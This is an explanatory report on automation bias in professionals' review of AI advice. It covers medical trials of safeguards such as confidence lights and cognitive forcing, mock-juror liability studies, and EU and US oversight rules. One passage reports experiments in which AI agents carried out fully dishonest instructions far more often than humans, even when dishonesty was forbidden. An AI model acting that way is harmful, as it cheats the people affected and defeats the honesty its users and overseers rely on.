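After finding that planted errors lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained physicians six vignettes, each with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. As a warning, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic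 reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A doctor can then spend most of her effort on the red cases.

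The published result is one total score for all six vignettes, so readers can't tell whether the warning also put physicians off good advice. If the warning made no difference where the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points where the advice was wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, that would raise the average score by 0.8 points. But if the warning lowered scores by two points where the advice was right, it must have raised them by about 17 where the advice was wrong. With the same AI, the average score would then fall by a point.

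The light is itself AI advice, and the trial probably overstated how well it works. GPT-5.1 was rating errors the researchers had planted. When it makes its own mistake, it has already selected the wrong answer and may well rate it highly. The other two models may make the same mistake, especially if all three work from the same incomplete summary. If a doctor forgets to type in her patient's long flight, none of them can take it into account. A light that isn't red would then give her another reason to accept the wrong diagnosis.

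False alarms are another problem. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. When half of the answers are wrong, as in the trial, four out of five red lights mark a real error. When only 5% are wrong, 1,000 cases produce 40 red lights for wrong answers and 190 for right ones, so about one in six marks a real error. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop responding to warnings when they see too many. The trial's six vignettes in one session are too few to produce this fatigue.

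### A record of similar cases

The warning combined ChatGPT's overall accuracy with a signal about the particular case. The overall figure may have contributed little, judging by a study of 272 people (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Predictions*; discussed in Gurney and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*). Participants judged from a few facts, such as age and job, whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a conventional prediction model rather than an LLM, and it was right 80% of the time.

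| What people saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. To produce the figure for similar people, the researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes and used it to sort people into groups. Participants then saw how often the AI had been right about the relevant group.

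This safeguard helped mainly by reducing under-reliance, not by making people more suspicious. When the AI was right, people who saw the local figure had about 2.2 times the odds of following it compared with people who saw only the prediction. When the AI was wrong, the odds of following it did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The average for wrong predictions hides two opposite effects. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the wrong predictions came with a reassuringly high local figure and half with a low one. A low figure cut the odds of following the wrong prediction by almost half, and a high one almost doubled them. When the AI was wrong but confident, people with the local figure followed wrong advice more than people who saw only the prediction. They followed it slightly less than people who saw the AI's confidence score, but that difference could be chance.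 These 2025 results don't support the claim by Gurney and colleagues, who apply the study to physicians, that local figures are especially valuable in such cases.

A hospital would struggle to produce local accuracy figures for a chatbot. It would need a store of past questions with verified answers, and a way to decide which of them resemble a new question, such as one about a 34-year-old with chest pain. It would also need many cases of each kind. If the chatbot was right in 33 of 40 similar cases, the screen would show 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 91%.

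### Marking the doubtful parts

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that showing people a prediction's uncertainty made them slightly more accurate than showing them the prediction alone, though the difference was barely significant. Uncertainty is harder to show for a chatbot's reply, because one paragraph may contain a well-known fact, a guess and a wrong dose.

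*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing a model's uncertainty. The study gave 192 graduates from outside medicine eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw individual words shaded by the model's uncertainty about them. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

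Shading words in the AI's answers raised agreement with it from 67% to 73%, with no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. This may be because the shading reflects the probability the model gave each word, rather than whether the answer is correct. A model can split its probability between two harmless synonyms and then give the name of the wrong drug a probability near 100%.

More worryingly, people checked less when they saw a score for each step. They clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the scores to judge reliability instead of looking for outside evidence. This is sensible only if the scores are accurate, and LLMs are often overconfident about wrong answers. None of the displays significantly changed the share of questions people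 answered correctly, which ranged from 62% to 66%. The displays also did not make people reject more good advice, so the problem was too little scrutiny rather than too much.

### Putting the evidence within reach

People are more likely to check an answer when checking is easier than working it out themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was the case. Showing the relevant paragraph of a guideline beside the answer might make checking easy enough, while a link to the full 40-page document may not.

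In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an LLM's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill ever repays the energy used to build it. Two documents were one click away on the same screen. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies where people had to follow links to other sites, between 10% and 28% followed them.

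Fluent explanations reduced this checking. Of the people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also had a written explanation. However, the explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. Source documents exist independently of the model, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that includes this study, warns that a readable explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

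Participants still used wrong verdicts 36% of the time and declined right ones 27% of the time. The study shows that people will read evidence when it is close by, but because every group had the documents, it does not show how much this improves their decisions. Declining a verdict meant asking for more research rather than calling the verdict false, so the 27% is a mild form of under-reliance. In medicine, that research could be another scan.

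Sources chosen by the AI also give little protection against omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests of medical advice. A chatbot that attributed the woman's chest pain to inflamed cartilage could cite a sound article on that condition. If the article didn't mention blood clots, her doctor could read all of it without noticing that the chatbot had left them out.

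### Answering before seeing the advice

Hospitals have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call these methods cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

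| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy people had lost to the wrong advice. But across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three-quarters from about 72% to 67%.

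Those figures make Δc 19 points and Δq 5 points. By the formula above, forcing would reduce accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 79% of the time. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages and assumes that people would treat a better AI the same way. Forcing could still be worthwhile where the errors it catches are much more harmful than the ones it causes.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. The designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't, although the second group presumably needs the help more.

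Safeguards tested later with LLMs have not removed the trade-off. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, then see GPT-4o's advice and answer again. For some, the researchers added a disclaimer about relying on the advice, highlighted its uncertain words, or replaced the answer with hints. These changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by reducing useful reliance as well. Hints also took people significantly longer to work through. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. A disclaimer is easy to add, but people who see the same one every day may stop reading it.

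Long documents need a different approach, because few managers will write their own report before reading the AI's. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

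The paper's abstract describes the questions about assumptions as the most effective way to reduce over-reliance. The group given those questions missed the fewest errors, but the difference was significant only when compared with the group that considered changed steps, not with people who had no questions. In one analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, feedback was less accurate with the assumption questions than with none. Participants thought the questions about changed steps were more helpful, although the group given them missed the most errors. An organisation that chose a safeguard based on staff preference could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

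Evidence from professional decisions is also discouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the trials by Everett and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first.

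### Training

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. In it, 58 physicians who had trained in using LLMs diagnosed up to six vignettes each. Those with access to an LLM scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, and both groups took about the same time per case. The researchers conclude that physicians need AI education, but the trial didn't test the effect of training because both groups had received it.

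Both groups had received the training, however, so the trial measured the benefit of having an LLM, not of learning about one. The scoring also favoured deference to the LLM, which alone scored about 83%, 11.5 points more than the physicians who used it. A physician who copied its answers without reading the vignettes would have outscored most colleagues who worked through them.

Benefiting from good advice and resisting bad advice can require opposite habits. Someone who accepts nearly all advice gains a lot when it is right but loses a lot when it is wrong. This would explain why trained physicians did so well in this trial, while those with 20 hours of training in the other trial lost 14 points when the advice contained planted errors. The gap between the physicians and the LLM also suggests that training did not eliminate under-reliance, though some physicians may have asked the LLM poor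 questions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. An overall accuracy figure did not significantly improve decisions in Behzad and colleagues' study, so a lecture that tells doctors how often a chatbot is right may not be enough. Practice on cases with known answers, including some where the chatbot is wrong, seems more promising because doctors would learn which kinds of error they miss. Payment and immediate feedback doubled the rate at which people overruled wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and a training course can supply the feedback more easily than a clinic.

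To test whether training helps doctors scrutinise AI advice, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to training or no training, give both groups right and wrong advice, and report the results for each kind of advice separately. Such a trial is worth running before the training is rolled out, because giving 500 doctors 20 hours each would take 10,000 hours, or roughly six years of one doctor's working time.

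### Comparing and combining them

The last column of the table shows whether each safeguard increases under-reliance.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Evidence | Cost | Likely failure | More right advice rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Which answers get attention | Scores 7.6 points higher | Extra AI ratings, false alarms | The models share an error | Not reported |
| Record of similar cases | Trust in each answer | 81.5% right, against 78.0% without AI | A large store of verified cases | A high figure beside a wrong answer | No, less |
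| Uncertainty marks | Which parts look doubtful | No gain in accuracy | Small | Marks replace outside checks | No sign of it |
| Sources beside the answer | Effort of checking | 64% opened every document | Reading time | Sources leave out what the AI missed | Not tested |
| Cognitive forcing | When and how hard people think | Wrong advice followed 48% of the time, against 64% | Time and goodwill | People go through the motions | Probably |
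| Training | Expectations and habits | No comparison with untrained doctors | 10 to 20 hours per doctor | Knowledge without checking | Not tested |

An organisation could reduce the time forcing takes by using it only on doubtful cases. Suppose a clinic gets 100 AI recommendations a day, five of them wrong, and a doctor needs four minutes to form her own view of a case. She would need 400 minutes to do this for every case. The imaginary light described earlier would be red for 23 of them, including four of the five errors. If the software hid the AI's answer only in those 23 cases until the doctor had given hers, she would need 92 minutes.

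One error a day would still get through without a red light. The clinic could also check ten of the other 77 cases at random, which would take another 40 minutes. The sample would include the unflagged error only about one day in eight, so it would do little to protect individual patients. But over several months the clinic would see how often the light misses an error, which it could not learn from the red cases alone. None of these experiments tested combining the light with random checks.

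## Who is responsible for a decision AI has shaped

In the imaginary clinic that made doctors answer first only in doubtful cases, about one wrong recommendation a day still came without a red light. If one of them harms a patient, the doctor who followed it may feel that the software was partly to blame. The patient's family may still blame the doctor, and a court may decide that the doctor, the hospital or the software company has to pay. These judgements can differ, so a doctor who feels little responsibility for a decision can still lose a lawsuit over it.

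### Whether people feel less responsible

How responsible people feel can affect how carefully they check automated advice. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias than those who did not. People may therefore check an AI's advice less carefully if taking it makes them feel less responsible for the decision.

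Experiments suggest that people can become less honest when they hand a task to a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people tasks in which cheating paid, such as reporting die rolls when higher numbers earned more money. Some participants had a machine do the reporting, and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they only had to set a goal.

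One explanation is moral distance. Someone who sets a machine's goal to "profit" never has to tell a lie or ask for one, so the cheating may feel less like her own act. Similarly, a manager who would never write "reject everyone over 50" might accept an AI's shortlist with nobody over 50 on it. Köbis and colleagues also found that machines carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Explicitly forbidding dishonesty made this less common but usually did not stop it.

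The experiments recorded what people did, not how responsible they felt, so moral distance is an interpretation of the results. The participants were also giving orders, whereas a doctor who asks a chatbot about chest pain is taking advice and doesn't want to cheat. To learn whether advice has the same effect on professionals, researchers would have to ask doctors or teachers how responsible they felt for similar mistakes made with and without AI.

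### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person protects the system and the company that made it.

One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but Elish argues that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them when doing so was especially difficult.

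Doctors seem to be in a similar position. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. The researchers noted that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

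Blame that follows this pattern can still be fair, since the doctor often does have the last word. The doctor with the chest-pain patient had typed in the long flight herself, so she had the information she needed to reject the chatbot's answer. The lawyers who filed invented cases had even more control, because they could have looked the cases up. Elish's idea fits better when the person could not have noticed the mistake, for example because the software had left the flight out of its summary of the patient's record without warning.

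### Whether a human reviewer makes a tool legitimate

In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green extended this criticism to rules that require human oversight. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and argued that people usually cannot do the checking these policies require. He also argued that the promise of human checking lets agencies adopt faulty or controversial tools that they might otherwise have had to defend. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the tool.

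The experiments on doctors, teachers and recruiters mostly support his claim about checking, although they also show that checking varies with expertise and the type of error. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because a hospital might have bought the same chatbot without promising that doctors would review its answers. But the promise makes objections easier to dismiss, because the hospital can tell critics who point to the chatbot's errors that a doctor will catch them.

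Defenders of human oversight can reply that its purpose is to make someone accountable as well as to catch errors. A patient sent home with a blood clot can go back to a named doctor, ask why she didn't order a scan, and complain if the answer is poor. A pupil can ask her teacher to look at a mark again. A chatbot can also give reasons when asked, but it has no licence to lose and cannot be made to put things right. The physicians Parsons and Rodman similarly argued that a human must take responsibility for the outcome of treatment.

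This reply gives a good reason to name someone, but it doesn't answer Green, because a person can be available for questions and still miss most of the AI's errors. It also depends on that person knowing why the decision was made. If a teacher can only read out the chatbot's paragraph about an essay, the pupil has a person to talk to but learns nothing about whether the mark is fair. A school could reasonably keep a teacher in charge of marks so that pupils have someone to appeal to, but it would still need separate evidence that the marks were accurate.

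### What mock jurors decide

In an American malpractice case, the patient usually has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably careful colleague would have, and that this caused the harm. Courts have decided few cases in which a doctor used AI, so researchers have tested how jurors might react.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main experiment in NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 lay people read about radiologists whose patients were suing them. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed and another a chest abnormality. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others read that an AI had also missed the problem or had flagged it. The researchers also gave some of them the AI's error rate. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

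| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and its error rate | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

According to Bettelheim, 78.7% of jurors in the chest case, which involved a lung cancer, sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's answer alone changed the verdicts. The six-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether an AI that misses the same bleed protects a radiologist when jurors don't know its error rate.

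The error rate in the table is the "false omission rate", the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. If an AI clears 1,000 scans and 10 of them show a bleed, the rate is 1%. Bernstein thinks people treat AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. A low rate might also persuade jurors that this bleed was hard to see, since a system that rarely misses one had missed it. Jurors who knew how often the AI was wrong were also more lenient towards radiologists who had contradicted it.

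Jurors have some reason to be harsher when the AI flagged the bleed, because the flag shows that the bleed was detectable and gave the radiologist a warning. But jurors see only the case in which she was wrong to reject the warning, since correct rejections don't lead to this kind of lawsuit. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, of which 10 show a real bleed, and a radiologist dismisses 80 of the 90 false alarms and one of the real bleeds. She was right in 80 of the 81 cases where she overruled the AI.

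### Why doctors may defer

The legally safest course for this radiologist is to order more tests whenever the AI flags something. She would find the bleed she had dismissed, but another 80 patients would have follow-up they did not need. Under the rule that weights errors by harm, this is worthwhile only if missing a bleed is more than 80 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. Missing a brain bleed might be that bad, but radiologists face similar legal pressure over conditions where a miss clearly isn't. Bernstein calls the result "defensive medicine" and warns that it raises costs and makes patients anxious.

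A related experiment by the same team found that a change in procedure could reduce doctors' risk of being held liable. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the team asked 282 people about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag.

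In both versions, the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The second reading made the radiologist look more careful without helping this patient. It might help other patients, but answering first did not improve doctors' overall accuracy in Everett and colleagues' or Xu and colleagues' trials. Double reading also leaves radiologists less time for other scans, so a hospital that introduced it for legal reasons would need to check whether it caught more bleeds.

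An earlier experiment suggests that the pressure to agree with AI extends beyond radiology. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Physicians who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care reduced their risk of liability, but those who rejected its advice to give unusual care got no similar protection.

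These participants all judged short written cases on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them. But lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do, and doctors may respond to the fear of a lawsuit as much as to its likelihood. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of the radiology studies, said that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of disagreeing and being wrong are too severe.

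Legal penalties for doctors who reject an AI's advice could improve care if the AI is right far more often than they are, because doctors would be more reluctant to contradict it. But a hospital couldn't then also rely on those doctors to catch the AI's mistakes. The more the law punishes them for rejecting the advice, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the advice was right.

### The proposed liability shield

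In November 2026 the AMA asked federal and state lawmakers to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the proposal, which would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and others would be responsible for the resulting harmful errors if they required doctors to use a particular product.

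The AMA's best argument concerns errors that a doctor can't see. An AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check what data it used. A triage system might misjudge how urgent a case is before any doctor hears about the patient. Holding the doctor liable for such errors would not make her more careful, because care would not have revealed them. The company that built the system or the hospital that connected it to the records could have prevented them.

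The argument is weaker when the error is visible. Most clinical AI is meant for a doctor who reviews its advice, so it is unclear whether a doctor who accepts an obviously poor recommendation has used it "as intended". If the shield covers her, she has one less reason to check the advice. If it doesn't, it will not help in many of the cases doctors fear, since a patient's lawyer can usually argue that a careful doctor would have noticed the error.

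In June 2026 the AMA's delegates also adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). A profession can consistently ask for authority over decisions and protection from hidden faults, but it is harder to justify also asking for protection from mistakes its members could have caught. The AMA has an obvious interest in drawing that line in doctors' favour.

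Bettelheim reports a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If a state adopted the AMA's shield but courts kept accepting this defence, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. Compulsory insurance for AI companies would not solve the problem, because an insurer pays only when the company is liable.

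Contracts can shift the cost of a patient's lawsuit from AI vendors back to doctors and hospitals. Under an indemnification clause in a vendor's contract, the customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that an AMA framework targets these clauses and divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems.

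Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama case shows that this rule is not yet settled. The lawsuits by ChatGPT users and their families will test it in a different situation, since those patients dealt with the chatbot directly rather than through a doctor.

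Responsibility could sensibly be divided according to who could have prevented the mistake. In the chest-pain case, small changes to the details would change the answer. If the doctor typed in the flight and the chatbot's advice didn't account for it, both she and the developer could have done better. If the hospital's software removed any mention of the flight before the chatbot or the doctor saw it, most of the responsibility belongs to the hospital or its supplier. If the hospital gave her four minutes per patient and told her to follow the chatbot unless she could document a reason not to, the hospital helped cause the mistake even though the information was on her screen.

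### The European rules

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and ignore, override or stop the system. They must also help overseers keep in mind that people may accept a system's output automatically or trust it too much.

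Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that suppliers may treat the duty to raise awareness of automation bias as a requirement to include a notice saying that it exists. A notice is unlikely to do much, since even 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts should read the Act's article on oversight as requiring measures that reduce the bias, because under it oversight must be effective.

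They also argue that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. Article 14 applies to the supplier, who controls the design of the screen and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload, staffing and training, which the hospital, school or employer controls. Article 26 requires these organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that organisations must deal with the causes they control.

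The Act does not name any other psychological bias, such as algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that suppliers might therefore design systems that encourage people to reject too much advice. This could lead to worse decisions where the AI is more accurate than the person overseeing it, as it was in several of the medical studies.

The duty will be hard to enforce. One bad decision can't show that an overseer relied too much on the AI, since she might have made the same mistake alone. People may also disagree about the correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from other researchers in which a supplier says that the selection rate for women should be at least 80% of the rate for men. If an employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75%, which fails the test. One more woman would have made it 100%, so the employer could reasonably call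 the shortlist fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who study the conditions of review, including timestamps that show how quickly people approved the AI's output.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which it updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

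- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include admissions, the assessment of learning, recruitment and emergency medical triage
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices

Only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. Even after these dates, a general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own phone may fall outside the high-risk category, because that category depends largely on the supplier's intended purpose. Many of the British doctors in the Royal College of Physicians' survey used chatbots this way.

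### The American rules

In 2016, the US Congress exempted decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the advice itself.

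In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on how it interprets these conditions. Its 2022 guidance expected software to give more than one recommendation, but the agency now does not intend to enforce the rules for medical devices against software that gives only one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that this applies only where a single option is "clinically appropriate", a term the FDA does not define. Software that requires clinicians to respond within about 24 hours still counts as a device.

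In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when GPT-4 gave them five possible diagnoses than when it gave one. The evidence is mixed on whether a single recommendation is more likely to mislead doctors because it leaves them no alternatives to consider, so the change in the guidance may matter less than the condition about independent review.

The FDA considers automation bias under that condition, and Cooley criticises the agency for supporting its concern with only one article, from 2004. Better evidence is now available, but it raises a different problem, which is that the legal test depends on whether the developer intends the doctor to review the basis for the advice. That intention does little to show whether she does. An LLM can also easily appear to meet the condition, because it can write a clear explanation for any recommendation, sound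 or not.

The exemption does not cover software intended for patients, to which the FDA's other policies still apply (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The agency is also considering a new framework for medical devices that use AI. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor their systems' performance, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

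### Oversight without time or information

Both sets of rules depend on a person who can judge the AI's output, but many organisations will appoint someone who can't. If a teacher has six hours to approve AI-suggested marks for 120 essays, and reading each essay properly takes eight minutes, she can read only 45. She must approve the other 75 on trust, even though her name will be on all 120 marks.

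More time would solve her problem, because she has the essays. It would not help a doctor who sees only an AI's summary of a patient's record, because she can't find what the summary omits without the record or the chance to question the patient. The AI Act normally requires at least two people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a facial recognition match, before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for a diagnosis or a mark.

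An overseer also needs to be free to disagree with the system. Article 14 gives her the power to override it, but she may hesitate to do so if her employer questions every override or she expects a jury to punish her for a wrong one.

Someone can't meaningfully oversee a decision by signing a form if she lacks the time, information or freedom to disagree. The law may not always take this into account. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a school would struggle to argue that giving a teacher three minutes per essay was the "necessary support". The American exemption for clinical decision software, however, depends mainly on how the developer designed the software, not on how busy the doctor is.

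An organisation could show that its oversight works by mixing cases with known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many she catches. This would provide the series of decisions that Laux and Ruschemeier say a court would need, and the evidence that Green wants before an agency adopts a tool. A school could do this safely with old essays, but a hospital would have to use past or invented cases and keep the planted errors out of real patients' records. If the reviewer caught few of the errors, the organisation could give her more time or better information, or it could stop describing her as a safeguard and have her hear complaints instead.
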